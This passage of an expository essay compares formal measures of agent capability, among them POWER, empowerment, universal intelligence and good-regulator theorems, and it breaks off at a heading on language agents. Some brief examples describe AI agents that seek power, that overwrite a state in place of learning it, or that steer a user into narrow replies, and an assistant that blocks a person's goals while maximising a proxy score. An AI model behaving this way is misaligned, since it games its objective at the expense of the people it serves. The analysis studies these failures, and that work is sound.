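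Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, answer part of this objection by extending AIXI to a wider class of goals, with a value for each possible history of actions and observations, though someone still has to supply those values.

Taylor instead proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any purpose. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples both need energy, so one can compare how well they obtain it. Because the definition concerns what an agent tends to achieve, a failure due to bad luck does not make the agent less intelligent.

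She offers this as a rough definition, without a formula, and notes some awkward cases. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible will gather few resources, even if it is very good at achieving that goal. A very impatient agent will also score badly, because gathering resources takes time. So although the definition doesn't depend on one final goal, it still favours some goals over others.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn a similar idea into mathematics by averaging over goals. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent starting in state $s$ can expect, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. They define

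$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The average is over many reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only collect the reward there. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If the agent always has to return from the second state on the next step, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and its POWER falls to about 0.58 when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

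The table compares the measures for the four rooms. Optimisation power is the average per step for an agent that always tries to reach its favourite state.

| Room | Optimisation power | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Noise | 0.85 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Clock | 0.85 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Lever, works 3 times in 4 | 1.62 bits | 0.7 | 0.79 bits |
| Lever, always works | 2 bits | 0.8 | 2 bits |

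POWER and empowerment rank the rooms the same way. They can disagree elsewhere, partly because empowerment depends on a fixed number of steps. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even.

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery ticket would make the reader rich, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses the plans the agent would actually follow. In a world with five possible final states, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. Once it learns to reach three of them, it scores 3/4, and when it can reach all five, it scores 5/6. This version is closer to a measure of capability because the score rises as the agent learns, while the world stays the same.

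### The choice of weights

A defender of information measures can reply that all these scores depend on weights that the facts about the world don't determine. Universal intelligence requires weights for environments, POWER requires weights for goals, and optimisation power requires the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimisation. Empowerment requires only $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probabilities of what each action leads to.

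This reply is strongest against universal intelligence. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the choice of machine affects the weights. Legg and Hutter knew this in 2007 and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that it can be enormous. They choose a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where one opening action leads to maximum reward forever and another leads to none. Every agent that takes the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every agent that takes the unrewarded one scores below 0.001. With suitable machines, AIXI can score close to 0, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

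Prediction has less of this problem. When a universal predictor forecasts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes its number of errors by at most a constant. This is because the next observation corrects a bad forecast. But an agent that starts out convinced that any departure from its routine leads to permanent disaster will never depart from it, so it will never find out that it was wrong.

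Leike and Hutter's machines are deliberately unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. The preference for simplicity is also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but those that take 100 or fewer determine almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

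The reply is less damaging to POWER, which anyone can calculate for a small world. POWER does depend on the weights, and if all the weight is on the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. But Turner and colleagues prove a result that doesn't rely on one set of weights. Suppose an agent could be in a dead end or in a pair of rooms where it can move freely or stay put, and the three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The dead end has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms does in the other four, so the rooms offer more POWER in most cases. The theorem extends this to any distribution of rewards, as long as one state's options include a copy of the other's. However, it counts every order equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice.

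Information measures also have weights, but they are harder to see. Suppose a robot can reach 8 of the 16 rooms in a building, and its actions have deterministic results. Its empowerment is 3 bits. If it is sent to one of the 16 rooms at random, it succeeds half the time. A robot that can reach only 4 rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits and succeeds a quarter of the time. Empowerment therefore ranks the robots in the same order as their success rates when every room is equally likely to be the goal. The additive formula for capability likewise counts bits of prediction and control regardless of what they are used for. All of these measures also require someone to choose which variables make up the state.

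So the reply shows that there is no neutral way to weight goals, but it doesn't show that information measures avoid weighting them. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows what an agent will have to do, but they are a poor choice for a hospital that wants a robot to deliver medicine to its eight wards. A robot that can reach 16 broom cupboards and none of the wards has an empowerment of 4 bits, while one that can reach all eight wards and nothing else has only 3 bits.

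## Whether prediction, control and success can stand in for one another

The hospital robot with more control was the less useful of the two. If such cases were rare, a researcher could measure whichever of prediction, control and success was easiest to measure and use it as a proxy for the other two. Some theorists have built examples in which an agent has one of the three and completely lacks another. Others have proved that an agent can't have much of one without some of another.

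### Knowing, controlling and overwriting

Csaky starts from the hypothesis that an agent's abilities to predict observations, work out hidden facts and control what happens next rise together. In his model, all of the agent's uncertainty comes from hidden facts that are fixed from the start. They include the state of the world, any unknown laws and the result of every future chance event. Given these facts and the agent's rule for acting, only one history can follow.

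The agent deals with this world through what Csaky calls bridges, such as cameras, grippers and search tools. Part of each bridge belongs to the agent and part to its surroundings. A robot can point its camera at a cupboard, but it will see nothing inside while the door is shut. A program can choose its query, but the owner of the database decides whether the program may run it. An agent may therefore lack knowledge because it is using its sensors badly or because something outside it blocks access.

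Suppose a closed box contains four lamps, each on or off, and all 16 patterns are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 4 bits. Someone will open the box in a minute, and an agent has to predict the pattern they will see. One agent, the reader, can look through a peephole but can't touch the lamps. Another, the resetter, can't look but presses a button that turns all four lamps off. Both predict the pattern perfectly. If someone then asks what the pattern was at the start, the reader is always right, while the resetter can only guess and is right one time in 16.

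The table adds two more agents that can't look. The surprise and uncertainty columns cover the four lamps, and the last column covers any lamps the agent can affect.

| Agent | Surprise at the final pattern | Uncertainty about the original pattern | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the lamps | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Can turn all the lamps off | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Can set each lamp on or off | 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
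| Can set eight lamps in another box | 4 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |

The resetter can leave the lamps in their original pattern or turn them all off. These outcomes differ unless the lamps were all off already, so it has 1 bit of empowerment in 15 cases out of 16, or 0.94 bits on average. Overwriting therefore takes very little control. Csaky proves that separations like these can be arbitrarily large. For example, an agent could know the state of a million lamps without being able to control any of them, or it could control a million lamps but know nothing about the four that matter.

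Overwriting a state is often sensible. Someone who wants a dark room can switch off every lamp without finding out which ones were on. Overwriting causes trouble when the original state mattered. A teacher who dictates the answers to a test can predict what every pupil will write, but won't find out what any of them know. Csaky gives the example of a language agent that forces a user into a narrow set of replies, which makes the next reply easy to predict without revealing what the user wants.

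### When one objective can replace another

Csaky's regret-transfer theorem, given earlier as the condition for a safe substitute, requires the gap between the two scores to be nearly the same for every option available to the agent, since $\Omega$ is the difference between the largest gap and the smallest. The scores don't have to be equal. If an agent's knowledge score were always 0.3 below its prediction score, the same option would be best on both. A small gap at the option the agent chooses doesn't guarantee that the substitute is safe.

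In the box, one can score prediction and knowledge as the share of the 4 bits the agent gets. Looking scores 1 for both and doing nothing scores 0 for both. If these are the only options, the gap between the scores is always 0, and an agent told to predict well will learn the pattern. The reset button scores 1 for prediction and 0 for knowledge. Adding it raises $\Omega$ to 1, which removes the guarantee. An agent told to predict well would then press the button if looking took slightly more effort.

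The theorem also covers agents that don't find the best option. If an agent's score is within $\eta$ of the maximum, it loses at most $\eta + \Omega$ on the other objective. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\Omega = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.15, and Csaky gives a pair of options for which the loss is exactly 0.15. If the two scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, $\Omega$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, because one score could be $\varepsilon$ higher than the other for one option and $\varepsilon$ lower for another.

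Csaky calls $\Omega$ the "exact obstruction" to using one objective in place of another, but a large $\Omega$ doesn't always lead to a loss. Suppose the box has no reset button, but the agent can look at the lamps and then start a machine that shuffles them at random. That option scores 1 for knowledge and 0 for prediction, so its gap is −1 and $\Omega$ is again 1. An agent told to predict well would look at the lamps without starting the machine, and it would lose nothing.

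Csaky also calculated what agents with common objectives would do in four small worlds. In each, the agent will later need four hidden bits.

| World | Objective | Later success | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can set eight irrelevant bits or read the four it needs | Empowerment | 6.2% | 4 |
| The agent has to prepare a sensor before using it | Information from the next step | 6.2% | 4 |
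| The agent can read the bits or overwrite the target | Prediction of the final state | 6.2% | 4 |
| Training rewards knowledge of only some of the bits | Training reward | 25% | 2 |

An agent guessing among 16 patterns would have a success rate of 6.2%. Csaky's own method, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, scored 100% in all four worlds. It rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty about the bits it needs and for getting into a position to observe or control them. It also penalizes control over irrelevant things.

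The agents optimised their objectives exactly, so the failures come from the objectives, not from poor search. But Csaky designed each world to expose one weakness, and his method starts with information about which bits matter. In the overwriting world, reading and overwriting score equally on prediction, so the failure depends on how the agent breaks the tie. Csaky acknowledges that an active-inference agent with the right model could match his method in some of these worlds if it planned far enough ahead. The calculations prove that the failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

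### How much control depends on knowledge

Suppose an agent has four switches, each of which flips one lamp, but can't see which lamps are on. From any given starting pattern it can produce all 16 patterns, so its empowerment is 4 bits, the same as for the agent that can set each lamp. But if it wants all the lamps off, it doesn't know which ones to flip, and it succeeds one time in 16. Csaky proves more generally that if different starting states require different actions to reach the same target, an agent that wants a guarantee must either rule out some of those states or have an action that works from all of them. Empowerment doesn't account for this need for knowledge because the calculation takes the starting state as given.

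Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on how much the knowledge can be worth. Let $X$ be the state of a system and $C$ the state of its controller. The reduction in the system's entropy then satisfies

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

$\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction in uncertainty that a controller can achieve without observing the system, and $I(X;C)$ is the information it gains by observing. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

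Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a controller that can either flip a single bit or leave it alone, and the four lamps work the same way. An agent that flips lamps without looking leaves all 4 bits of uncertainty, because every pattern is still equally likely. If it looks at three lamps, it can turn those three off and leave 1 bit. The reset button removes all 4 bits without any information, because it overwrites every pattern with the same one. Touchette and Lloyd note that their controller needs information only because its available actions can't merge different states into one.

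An agent can also waste information. If it looks at all four lamps but two of the switches are broken, it gathers 4 bits but removes only 2. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calls a controller optimal when every bit it gathers removes a full bit.

Controlling a chaotic system requires a steady supply of information. Suppose a controller knows a particle's position to within 1 centimetre, and every action it could take doubles that range to 2 centimetres. To keep the particle within 1 centimetre, the controller needs 1 bit of information at each step to tell which half of the range the particle is in. Touchette and Lloyd apply this argument to the logistic map, a simple equation with chaotic behaviour that can be controlled by small, well-timed adjustments. A controller that stopped observing would soon lose track of the system, however strong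 its motors were.

According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), the inequality covers a single step of control, although Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of costs. The inequality also concerns entropy, not whether the final state is good. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

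### Whether a good regulator has to be a model

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate it well. They considered a system, such as the aircraft around an airport, and a regulator, such as the control tower, that together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, and they called such a regulator a model of the system.

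Suppose the weather has three equally likely states and a heating controller knows which one it is in. In two of them, its response makes the room warm. In the third, it tosses a coin between a response that makes the room warm and one that leaves it cold. The room is then warm with probability 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the controller always picks the warm response instead, the entropy falls to 0. The proof extends this reasoning to any regulator that responds to one state in ways that lead to different outcomes. Such a regulator can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more likely overall. If a regulator tosses a coin between responses that lead to the same outcome, the toss doesn't affect the entropy, but Conant and Ashby call that regulator unnecessarily complex.

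However, a regulator that always does the same thing also responds to the same state in the same way. The agent that presses the reset button whatever the pattern is therefore a perfect regulator by this definition, and counts as a model of the four lamps even though it has no information about them. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this point generally. It also repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 °F (177 °C), which the definition would count as a success.

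A commenter in the discussion *fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a regulator that lets a city's streets fill with garbage because that is the easiest outcome to guarantee. Others reply that "good" only meant "regular", and that the outcome variable can be chosen so that lowering its entropy means getting what you want. Their reply makes the definition of success more reasonable, but a regulator that always gives the same response still isn't a model.

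Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition of a model is so permissive that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need one. He thinks a model must make predictions that represent things in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

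Several people have tried to repair the good regulator theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to regulators with imperfect information and to outcomes that are partly random. In John Wentworth's version, the regulator observes the system and stores something in memory before it receives its task, which gives it a reason to remember what it observed.

Suppose an agent looks at the four lamps, someone closes the box, and a card then names one lamp whose state the agent has to report. If the card could name any of the four, the agent's memory must distinguish all 16 patterns. If the card always names the first lamp, 1 bit is enough. An agent therefore has to keep a full model when it might face many different tasks and has limited chances to look again, while a good habit is often enough for one fixed task.

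*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original claim but changes what it means to have a model. In this version, the agent succeeds if it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that could accompany it while the agent is succeeding, and treat this list as the agent's belief about the environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

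The theorem holds for anything that regulates successfully in a deterministic world with discrete time steps, including a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial and that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Their result doesn't distinguish agents that have learned about their surroundings from those that haven't, unless someone also measures how much the beliefs respond to evidence.

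### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest result connecting success to prediction. It proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with several steps, an outsider can estimate $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, from the agent's choices alone. This estimate is what the paper means by a model, and it is more demanding than a constant response or a doorstop's single belief.

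A goal in their framework is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, and it can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. A competent robot will probably choose the option more likely to work. The proof uses many such choices to estimate a probability.

For example, suppose that each search by the can-collecting robot drains its high battery with probability 1/4, and that the robot recharges after each drain. Over its next 20 searches, it succeeds if it turns left first and the battery drains at most $k$ times, or if it turns right first and the battery drains more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 4, turning right succeeds with probability 0.59, so a good robot turns right, but when $k$ is 5, turning left succeeds with probability 0.62, so it turns left. The switch at 5 out of 20 suggests to an observer,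 who doesn't need to look inside the robot, that the probability of draining is about 1/4.

Let $n$ be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal that the agent can handle. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success on any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The error in each recovered probability $P$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

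If $P$ is 1/4 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.065 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.0065 for goals with 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals must have a rough model, since the error is at most 0.19. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 1/1,000, a competent agent with 101 sub-goals could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. A generally competent agent can therefore know almost nothing about rare accidents.

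The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes fatal states, where a good model might matter most. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the state fully and never chooses at random.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has to achieve goals on the next step, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Suppose the can-collecting robot has to make its battery low on the next step. Waiting never drains the battery, so the robot should search, whether searching drains it with probability 1/4 or 3/4. It needs to know which action is better but not by how much. Over many steps, small differences in probability add up and start to change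 which plan is best.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result more believable for imperfect agents, though the test world was tiny.

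*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, as long as the failure rate is below 1/2. At higher rates, an agent could meet the standard without knowing anything, by tossing a coin between any two alternatives. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

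His extension to agents that can't see the whole state is more surprising, because it covers even an agent that can't tell any two states apart. The goals in his proof are about the real state, and the agent can achieve them by wandering at random, without knowing when it has succeeded. Its only informed decision is its first choice between alternatives, which it can't make well without knowing the probabilities. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about observations, such an agent wouldn't need to know anything about the underlying world. He also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, since wandering would no longer be good enough.

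These theorems show that success implies prediction, but the converse doesn't hold, as Tom and his umbrella showed. They also don't show how an agent uses what it knows. Richens and colleagues stress that the agent's choices contain the model whether or not the agent plans with it. The model covers what actions do, not what was true before the agent acted. The resetter's certainty that its button turns every lamp off would count as accurate knowledge of the button, even though the resetter never learns the pattern.

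### Bits of control and goals within reach

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) connects success to control. It considers a person who has one of $N$ possible goals and an AI assistant that doesn't know which. Its measure of success is the sum, over all $N$ goals, of the probability that the person would reach the goal if she tried. The measure therefore depends on what she would actually do, while POWER assumes the best possible plan.

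Their main result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

$G$ is the person's goal and $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows. $I(G;\xi)$, called goal revelation, is how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching the states. $I(A \to \xi)$ is the information that her actions pass to the states, $\mathfrak{E}$ is her empowerment, and $B$ is a minimum that depends on her success rate.

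If an agent reliably reaches whichever goal she has, and no two goals can be achieved together, an observer can tell her goal from the result. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so her actions must carry at least enough information to identify it. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could carry, so it must be at least as high as the amount her actions carry.

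In the simplest version, where the goals are equally likely and don't overlap, the minimum is

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $e$ is her average failure rate and $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. With four goals and no failures, she needs at least 2 bits of empowerment. If she succeeds 90% of the time, she needs at least 1.37 bits, and if she succeeds half the time, at least 0.21. A success rate of 25% requires none, because she could do that well by picking a result at random.

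Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much people's actions must reveal about their goals when those goals overlap. It depends on how often people reach the goal they are pursuing and how often they would satisfy a goal by chance. If users of a product succeed 80% of the time and chance would give 25%, their actions must reveal at least 0.96 bits about their goals. A company that knew what each user was trying to do could calculate this minimum from its records and check whether its users were losing control over time.

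Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments to see how closely the measures agree in ordinary cases. Each environment had 50 states, and a person in it had eight actions and five possible goals. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the guaranteed minimum was 0.274 bits. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest empowerment in 57.8% of environments and the highest guaranteed minimum in 41.8%.

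Two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so comparing this level of agreement to a coin flip, as they do, understates it. The state with the highest minimum was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. On this evidence, an agent that maximised one of these scores would usually do well on another. But every outcome in these environments was one of the person's goals, and she always chose the action most likely to achieve her current goal. If either condition fails, the measures can disagree completely.

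In one example, a person has four goals, three time steps and a board with seven switches. If the assistant lets the board respond but blocks every move towards a goal, she can flip one switch or none at each step. These eight choices per step give her 9 bits of empowerment, but she can't reach any of her goals. If the assistant instead freezes the board and lets her move towards her goals, only 13 different histories are possible, so her empowerment falls to 3.70 bits, but she can reach all four goals. An assistant told to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches and block her goals. With more switches or more steps, its preference for the useless board could grow without limit.

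In the other example, a person has two possible goals and a device that gives her the one she wants 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the wiring, so that trying for either goal can only produce the other. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still tell from the result what she was trying to do. Her empowerment also stays the same, because her actions still select between the same two results. But her success rate falls from 90% to 0%. If she found out about the swap, she could try for the opposite of what she wanted and get back to 90%. She has as much control as before and lacks only an accurate prediction of what her actions will do.

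## Whether the scores measure the agent or its situation

The person with the rewired device kept all her empowerment while her success rate fell to zero. The same mismatch occurs whenever someone uses controls they don't understand. An experienced pilot and a passenger who has never flown have the same empowerment at the controls of a plane, because it responds to the controls in the same way for both, although only the pilot can land. A general measure of capability has to rank the pilot higher.

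The tie follows from the definition, which takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, regardless of who is choosing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the way of choosing that gives the maximum "a device for scoring the state". Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treats empowerment as depending on the state, on how the environment changes and on which actions are available, but not on the agent's policy.

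Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, accept this. They treat empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its surroundings, not as a score for a particular controller, and propose dividing it by the energy the agent uses. If two robot arms can each reach 64 positions, both have 6 bits of empowerment. If one arm uses 3 joules per movement and the other uses 12, they get 2 and 0.5 bits per joule. This ratio is a sensible way to compare the arms, whoever is operating them.

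### What the agent does with its options

Without the maximum, the score depends on the agent. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, distinguish potential empowerment, which rates a state, from effective empowerment, which rates a set of policies. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that the agent's behaviour actually produces.

This can rank the agents in the wrong order. In the lever room, someone who understands the levers and needs the same state all day will keep pulling one lever and score 0 bits, while a toddler who pulls them at random scores 2 bits. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal. She could send the ball in many directions, but wanting to score leaves her only one option, so her effective empowerment is lowest when she is about to get what she wants.

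Changing the goal from trial to trial helps only if the calculation includes the goal. Suppose an experimenter names one of the four states at random before each pull. An expert pulls the right lever, and a beginner guesses. For both, the lever and the next state share 2 bits of information. The named goal and the next state share 2 bits for the expert and 0 for the beginner. This second quantity is the goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure. It requires a list of goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

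### The control an agent believes it has

Wilson and colleagues suggest another way to make the score depend on the agent as well as its situation. They distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities.

In one example, a T-shaped maze has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right, or go to a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent can't predict any difference between them and they count as one option. Going to the cue counts as another, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. After seeing the cue, the agent expects a different observation from each of its three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once it enters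 an arm, it stays there and sees the same thing forever, so its empowerment is 0.

The cheese doesn't move when the agent looks at the cue. An observer who knew where the cheese was would have assigned the agent 1.58 bits of empowerment from the start, so the 0.58-bit increase reflects what the agent has learned. In this example, subjective empowerment does measure something about the agent.

Overconfidence also raises an agent's subjective empowerment. If an agent in the noise room is certain that its four buttons select the next state, its subjective empowerment is 2 bits, even though its objective empowerment is 0. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", which is what the agent can actually do given its mistakes and preferences, but they say they lack a working definition of it.

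Testing the agent's beliefs against results would remove part of the problem. An experimenter could pull levers at random and ask the agent for the probability of each next state. Each pull would score $\log_2(q/0.25)$, where $q$ is the probability the agent gave to the state that occurred. The lower bound on mutual information that agents use when they learn a model scores predictions in the same way. The table gives the average score in bits for agents with different beliefs.

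| Agent's belief | Lever room | Noise room |
|---|---|---|
| 97% sure what each lever does, and right about the lever room | 1.96 | −2.99 |
| 97% sure what each lever does, and wrong about the lever room | −4.64 | −2.99 |
| All four states equally likely | 0 | 0 |

A test like this would rank the pilot above the passenger, and the passenger above someone who had learned the controls backwards. But it measures only knowledge, so it wouldn't distinguish Nadia, who uses her weather forecasts, from Tom, who doesn't.

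### How the description changes the score

Suppose the lever room also has a display, which the agent can set to any of 16 symbols while pulling a lever. The display affects nothing else. If it counts as part of the state, the agent's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 6, because the agent can now produce 64 combinations of lever outcome and symbol. An agent in another room with eight useful levers and no display has 3 bits, so it ranks higher only if the first agent's display is not counted.

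Wilson and colleagues ran into this problem with their maze. The version in a standard software package describes position, reward and context separately, which gives 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent sees the cue. They had to build a simpler maze to show empowerment increasing after the agent sees the cue.

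Researchers usually deal with this by choosing which variables count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the definition as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. The choice can change how the agent behaves. *Scaling Empowered Agents* put a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When all 42 variables counted, including the robot's joint angles, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball, and its skills consisted of kicking the ball in different directions.

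Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the variables the agent has preferences about. That would exclude the useless display, but the score would then depend on those preferences.

The score also depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks. Belikov's example works like a lamp with two buttons. The agent makes two presses, and the lamp comes on only if they are on different buttons. Nothing visible happens after one press, so empowerment is 0 over one step but 1 bit over two. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) calculated the score for every square of two rooms joined by a door. When the agent looked only a step or two ahead, the doorway and the middle of each room scored highly. When it looked about 20 steps ahead, the high scores were concentrated around the doorway.

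In a chaotic system, a longer horizon can first raise the score and then destroy it. Suppose a pointer on a dial starts at zero, and the agent can either leave it there or turn it by 1/1,024 of a full turn. Vibration adds a random amount of up to 1/1,024 of a turn. At each later step, a mechanism doubles the pointer's angle, starting again from zero after a full turn. The agent can act only once, and it sees only which sector of the dial the pointer is in. Its empowerment depends on the horizon and on the number of sectors:

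| Sectors on the dial | 1 step | 6 steps | 9 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 16 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The doubling magnifies the agent's nudge until it is large enough to see, but it also magnifies the vibration. After ten steps, the pointer is equally likely to be anywhere, whatever the agent did. The result of comparing this agent with another could therefore depend on whether the evaluator chooses a horizon of nine steps or ten.

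Resolution is also a problem in continuous worlds because every slightly different result can count as a separate option, as with the pendulum. Belikov shows that empowerment can become infinite without noise. A slider on a one-metre rail has 100 positions measured in centimetres (6.6 bits) and 1,000 measured in millimetres (10 bits). Doubling the length of the rail adds only 1 bit.

Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report the horizon, the resolution and the assumptions about noise, and to keep the resolution the same when comparing systems. This is enough for the slider, because switching to millimetres adds 3.3 bits to every rail's score, so a longer rail still ranks above a shorter one. It doesn't settle the ranking for the useless display or the dial, where two reasonable conventions can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

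### Whether a higher score means better performance

*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a result about an agent that has a set of skills, learns which states carry rewards, and picks the best skill for them. If the world has a finite number of states and the rewards favour no state in advance, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the agent's average reward. But the paper calls this "a bound, not a ranking result", because a state with less empowerment can still lead to more reward.

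For example, one agent has two levers that always work, each leading to a different state. Another has three levers, each of which leads to its own state 7 times in 8 and otherwise to one of the other two. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.92. But if each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agents see the rewards before choosing, the first averages 0.67 and the second 0.70, because the third option adds more than the unreliability takes away.

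The paper proves that in continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the agent gains almost nothing from being able to choose. A robot that could put a cup in any of a million distinguishable positions within the same millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly any task would depend on which position it chose.

Large worlds also make the score hard to measure. Nobody can list every state of a web browser, so researchers train a neural network to estimate the mutual information. In a common method, InfoNCE, the network sees an action and several possible futures and picks out the real one. The better it does, the more information the action must carry about the future. But with N candidates, the estimate can't exceed log₂ N bits. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits, even if the agent could reach any of a million pages and the true value was about 20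 bits.

An estimate can also be high when the agent does nothing meaningful. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports this in one version of its experiment with all 42 variables, where the network learned to recognise tiny changes in the robot's movements and the robot learned to make them.

The paper's method has another effect that is more useful for ranking agents. Because it estimates empowerment from the skills an agent has learned, poor skills lower the estimate even if the situation offers many options. In Crafter, a simplified game like Minecraft, the estimate rose steadily during training, although the rules of the game stayed the same. The agent learned to complete 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that didn't use the game's rewards. Part of the increase in estimated empowerment presumably came from better skills and part from reaching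 better situations.

### A test on language agents

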